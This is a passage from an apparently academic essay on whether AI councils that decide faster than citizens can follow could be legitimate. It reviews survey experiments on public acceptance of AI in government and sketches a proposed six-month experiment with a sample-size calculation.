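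Citizens could also keep a rival fast council ready to take over. This would let them remove bad officials easily, and Rost thinks any workable arrangement would probably need several systems that check one another. But citizens would still depend on fast councils in general. Pettit regards living under some state as a historical necessity, not a sign that any particular state dominates its people. Dependence on fast councils might come to look equally natural, but a country that let its last engineers retire would have caused that dependence itself.

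### Do democratic standards condemn the council by definition?

Most of these objections come from philosophers who already believe in democracy. If they define legitimacy in terms of what citizens can follow and control, a ruler beyond citizens' control fails by definition, and the argument seems circular. This charge applies directly to Rost, who judges a superintelligent governor by six standards drawn largely from democratic and republican theory and finds that it fails four of them for structural reasons.

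He answers first that the standards are not rigged. A rigged test, he argues, would fail every existing institution, but these standards give mixed results. Central banks, for example, largely satisfy accountability, while emergency powers strain the requirement that people be able to correct a ruler.

This does not fully answer the charge. A job application that required a birth certificate would accept some human applicants and reject others, but it would still exclude every AI system. Standards that work well for human institutions may likewise rest on an assumption that holds only for humans. Rost also treats failure on any one standard as enough to reject a proposal, although he admits that existing institutions do not meet all six perfectly.

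His other answer is better. He acknowledges the democratic commitments and asks whether each failure reveals a fault in the proposed ruler or a limit of the theory. For example, the demand that citizens be able to follow a government's reasons assumes that rulers and ruled think in similar ways, which has always been true until now. But this answer makes his verdict conditional. Such a ruler would be illegitimate by the standards democrats now hold, and an instrumentalist can accept that and reject the standards. Rost leaves open whether anyone could build a more permissive theory, perhaps one based purely on outcomes, without giving up commitments that are central to democracy.

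The charge has less force against a council that is merely fast. The two grid councils think at the same speed and have the same record, but only the permanent one fails Pettit's standard. It fails because nobody can remove it, not because it is fast, and a human government that nobody could remove would fail for the same reason.

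## Do people accept rule by results or by AI systems?

The permanent grid council could fail Pettit's standard and still be popular. After twenty years of reliable heating, nine in ten people might tell a pollster they trusted it. Their trust would make the council's work easier, but the tenth person, who wants to know why nobody may remove it, would still have no answer.

A council can also deserve more support than it gets. Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, warn that people may reject an AI system as illegitimate even if it makes good decisions and the government introduced it openly and fairly.

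Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, argue that international organisations find it easier to get others to comply when people believe they are legitimate, much as Scharpf argued about governments. On a power grid, even a small loss of compliance can cause a shortage. Suppose a million households own an electric car that draws 7 kilowatts while charging, and the grid council asks them all to wait until eleven at night. If 90% comply, the rest draw 700 megawatts. If only 80% comply, the rest draw 1,400, and the council has to find another power station's worth of electricity or cut off some customers.

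### Who divided up the EU budget?

In April 2019, Starke and Lünich ran an online experiment with 572 members of a German volunteer panel. Everyone read about 250 words on how the EU divides its annual budget and saw the same pie chart of the result. Only the last paragraph differed. It said either that EU politicians make the decision, as they do now, that an AI system makes it alone, or that politicians decide based on the system's suggestions.

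Participants then rated the arrangement on five-point scales. For input legitimacy, they said whether people like them could influence the decision. For throughput, they said whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate. For output, they said whether the process would achieve goals such as better transport links and a cleaner environment, and whether they agreed with the decision.

The existing process scored 1.90 for input, so few participants thought that citizens had much say over the EU budget. Participants rated the AI system acting alone lower on every measure. When politicians decided with its help, participants rated input lower but saw no clear difference in the process or the results.

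The low output ratings cast doubt on the idea that a council can win people over by its results. Everyone had seen the same budget, yet people who thought an AI system had drawn it up agreed with it less and expected it to achieve less. However, the participants were judging a plan, and nobody had told them that the system's earlier budgets had worked. A long record of results, such as twenty years of figures on power cuts, might persuade people who would distrust a proposed budget.

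The throughput ratings also don't capture everything Schmidt means by throughput. Her criteria include accountability and transparency, which nobody could assess from one paragraph. Ratings of "fair, satisfactory and appropriate" are closer to a measure of general approval.

### Where should the wind turbines go?

The panel in the 2019 experiment was unusually well educated, and each group had fewer than 210 people. In *With AI through the energy crisis?*, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) used similar questions in a larger, preregistered study. In summer 2022 they surveyed 1,205 Germans, with quotas to match the population by age, gender and education. Some participants read about a citizens' council that chose areas for new wind turbines. The rest read about an AI system that proposed sites using technical data and information about local acceptance. In both versions, a regional authority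 had to approve the choice.

The table shows how far each arrangement's rating was above or below that of the arrangement without AI:

| What people rated | EU budget, AI alone | EU budget, politicians with AI | Wind turbines, officials with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' influence (input) | −0.49 | −0.26 | −0.23 |
| Fairness of the process (throughput) | −0.35 | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| Achieving the goals (output) | −0.22 | −0.08 | +0.01 |
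| Agreement with the decision (output) | −0.35 | +0.03 | −0.06 |

Every difference in the column for AI alone is statistically significant. In the other two columns, only the differences in input are.

The wind-turbine study supports the finding of "no difference" with a more precise estimate. In the budget experiment, AI assistance could plausibly have lowered throughput legitimacy by about a quarter of a point. In the wind-turbine study, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.11 to a gain of 0.09, so any effect is probably small.

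The study gives less evidence about why people rated AI lower on input. Lünich and colleagues point out that they compared the AI system with a citizens' council, which German planners do not routinely use. People may have missed the public discussion more than they disliked the software. The gap might have been smaller if the study had compared AI with ordinary officials.

The two arrangements may also have been too similar, so some of those who saw "no difference" may hardly have noticed that they differed. People who had read about the AI system rated the role of technical applications at 3.6 out of 5, while those who had read about the citizens' council rated it at 3.2. The gap was larger in the budget experiment, where a similar question produced ratings of 4.2 for politicians with AI and 2.1 for politicians alone.

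Lünich and colleagues also tested whether a crisis makes people more willing to accept AI. Half of the participants read a statement by Robert Habeck, then Germany's economics minister, that described energy as a weapon. Reading it did not change their view of either arrangement. But Russia had invaded Ukraine five months earlier and gas was already scarce, so even participants who had not read the statement thought that national security played some part in the decision.

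Neither study supports a grid council that acts alone. People accepted AI proposals when humans made the final decision, and the wind-turbine study did not include a version without human approval. The pension council could work the same way, since a parliament has a month to consider each rule. Having an official sign the grid council's decisions might reassure the public, but she could not properly consider 500 of them a day.

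### Helping politicians or replacing them

Direct questions show the same divide between AI that helps politicians and AI that replaces them. In November 2024, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, asked 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan whether they would support each of these. On a scale from 1 (no support at all) to 5 (complete support), the averages were:

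| | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps members of parliament make better decisions | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| AI or robots take decisions for politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

Nearly four in five British respondents gave the lowest possible answer when asked about AI taking decisions, and almost half also rejected AI that only helps with decisions. Japanese respondents were less hostile and distinguished less between the two uses. The figures exclude anyone who skipped a question or answered "don't know", about a quarter of the British sample, so people without a settled opinion are largely missing.

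People's general feelings about AI explained their support for its use in governing better than age, education or politics did. Those who thought AI was beneficial, or knew how it could help them, were more supportive, and those who were afraid of it were less so. In the UK, people who trusted the government were more willing to let AI help members of parliament, but no more willing to let it make decisions in their place. Trust in the people who govern does not seem to extend automatically to AI that replaces them.

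*Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government* (König, 2023) reports a survey of 1,115 Germans about six uses of AI, from routine paperwork to standing for election. Support was lower for uses that gave AI more authority, and only routine paperwork scored above the midpoint of the support scale. About one in ten respondents rated AI replacing politicians at or above the midpoint.

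König also looked at how people thought democracy ought to work. People were less willing to let AI replace politicians if they valued opposing views and the freedom to keep challenging decisions, or if they thought politics should carry out the one true will of the people. Support was higher among people who preferred to leave politics to the politicians, and among those who wanted the government to give citizens whatever they currently asked for. König concludes that acceptance comes from citizens who are fine with anything that works, as long as it meets their demands. These citizens are also the most likely to find the argument from results convincing.

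People who wanted experts to govern were no more favourable to AI than anyone else. König suggests they have human experts in mind. If so, they might welcome a council of emulated economists but reject one of AI systems, although neither he nor the other researchers asked about emulated people.

These links are modest. König's full set of factors explained only about 16% of the variation in support for replacing politicians. When he combined all six questions into one scale, the link with liberal-democratic views was no longer statistically significant.

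Other polls have found far more enthusiasm, but results can depend heavily on the wording of the question. König reports a 2021 survey by IE University in which about 45% of Germans and 65% of Spaniards approved of giving parliamentary seats to an AI. The question also included a cut in the number of human members, so some respondents may have been approving of fewer politicians rather than of AI.

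Starke and Lünich, Lünich and colleagues, and König all collected their answers before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, when few people had ever held a conversation with an AI system. Two years after that release, Pickering and colleagues still found strong opposition to AI making politicians' decisions. Their survey cannot show whether opposition had grown or shrunk, because they asked each person only once, and in different countries from the earlier studies.

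### Do people want a fair process or the right result?

Researchers disagree about what makes people regard a governing body as legitimate. Dellmuth and colleagues contrast two findings. Bernauer and Gampfer found that people think more highly of global environmental bodies that involve civil society groups, while Edwards found that opinions of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and the World Trade Organization depend mainly on how people think these bodies affect their own country's economy.

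To compare the two explanations, Dellmuth and colleagues surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States in 2016. Most participants read one sentence praising an international organisation and then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 10. A control group gave a rating without reading anything. The sentences about the United Nations (UN) and military conflicts included these:

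- The UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public.
- The UN responds on time to military conflicts.
- UN actions on military conflicts are effective.
- UN actions on military conflicts strengthen democracy in affected countries.

The experiment used similar sentences about the UN's work on climate change and the IMF's work on the economy. Across all three subjects combined, every kind of praise raised confidence, by 0.26 to 0.53 points. The largest effect is about as big as the ordinary gap in confidence between the UN Security Council and the IMF. Sentences about procedure added 0.38 points on average and sentences about performance added 0.43, a difference too small to mean much. The effects were clearest for the IMF, and none was statistically significant for climate change.

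The grid council could truthfully make two of these claims, since it could meet in public and would certainly respond on time. In the pooled results, public meetings raised confidence by 0.43 points and prompt responses raised it by 0.46. People did not have to sit through a meeting for its openness to raise their confidence, so a council could get the same increase from a public debate that would take a listener 2.7 years to hear.

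Each participant read only one sentence about each subject, so the experiment could not show what happens when good results come with poor procedure, and it does not test Schmidt's rule about which kinds of legitimacy can make up for others. The control group read nothing, so some of the increase might come from reading anything positive about the organisation. But if that were the whole explanation, praise should have worked just as well for climate change.

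Engel's *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment he and his colleagues published in 2024. Participants earned money from a tedious task and owed 30% of it in tax, which went to one or more of ten organisations. By default, a random draw picked the recipient. Participants could pay to have the group vote instead, under one of three rules: the winner received all the money, the three most popular organisations shared it, or every organisation received a share in proportion to its votes.

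People paid more for rules that gave them more influence, and they also paid their taxes more honestly under those rules. Most participants believed, correctly, that the others would vote for organisations they themselves found acceptable, so Engel concludes that they were buying influence to get the result they wanted, rather than for the sake of having a say.

That interpretation is reasonable, but the evidence does not rule out others. Someone who valued a vote for its own sake would also have paid for one, and might also have expected to like the outcome. The two motives could be told apart if some participants already knew that the draw would pick their favourite, because anyone who still paid for a vote would be paying for something other than the result.

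In the wind-turbine study, how much people liked wind power predicted their agreement with the decision far better than whether AI had been involved. It was also the best predictor of whether they thought the process was fair. People seem to have judged the process partly by whether they wanted its result, although those who trust planners may simply like wind power more.

However, personal treatment may matter more than either votes or policies. Engel cites research by Tyler and others suggesting that people obey the law mostly because of how officials or courts have treated them or someone close to them. The grid council, which has time to answer every letter, could do well by this measure. But Engel also warns that transparency can damage trust by making occasional mistakes widely known, as the panel's random audits would.

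It is hard to predict how forgiving people would be of an AI system's mistakes. Lünich and colleagues cite Waldman and Martin, who found that human mistakes reduce a decision's legitimacy more than an algorithm's mistakes do, but also Dietvorst's work, in which people became reluctant to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make a bad choice.

### Testing a council too fast to follow

None of these researchers asked people about a governing body that decides faster than citizens can follow, or studied people who had lived under one for long. Engel's participants came closest to being governed, because they lost real money under the rules, though only in a laboratory. The other participants read a short description or answered questions about an idea.

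An experiment could test both over six months. Each participant would earn money by running a simulated workshop that needs electricity, and a software council would decide whose power to cut when supplies ran short. The experimenters would assign people at random to one of four groups:

| | Two hours without power a week | Five hours without power a week |
|---|---|---|
| 5 decisions a week, with 5 pages of reasons | Easy to follow, good results | Easy to follow, poor results |
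| 500 decisions a week, with 500 pages of reasons | Too much to follow, good results | Too much to follow, poor results |

Workshops in the same column would lose the same amount of power, so the two groups would differ only in how much there was to follow. Each workshop would have its own meter, which participants could compare with the council's figures.

Behaviour would be better evidence than the confidence ratings the experimenters could collect every month. Once a week, the council would ask everyone to switch off for an hour, which would cost them a little money. The share who agreed would measure the kind of acceptance a real grid needs. Every two months, participants would also vote on whether to replace the council with a slower human manager.

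If people care only about results, the two groups that lose two hours a week should comply equally often, however many decisions their councils make. If they also want to be able to follow their council, the group whose council makes 500 decisions should comply less. And if good results can make up for a council being hard to follow, the number of decisions should matter less to people who lose two hours than to those who lose five.

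Detecting that last pattern takes many participants, because it means comparing two differences. For an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is:

*n* = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*σ* ÷ *δ*)²

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of people's ratings and *δ* is the gap between the two differences. In the wind-turbine study, input ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.95. If the gap were 0.23 points, the size of the AI effect there, each group would need about 535 people, or 2,140 in all. The experimenters would have to recruit more because some people would drop out within six months.

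In the fifth month, a simulated storm could black out every workshop for a day. People who had been able to read the council's reasons might forgive it because they understood the risk, or blame it more because they could see what it had overlooked. If people trusted the fast council only for its results, their compliance should fall sharply and recover only when the results improved.

This design suits the grid council better than the pension council, whose results would take too long to arrive. For the pension council, every group would receive one rule a month about how to save part of their earnings, with the payout at the end. All would get a five-page justification, and half would also get access to 10,000 pages of debate. The experimenters could see whether people trust a rule more when they know it was debated at length, and whether anyone opens the debate file.
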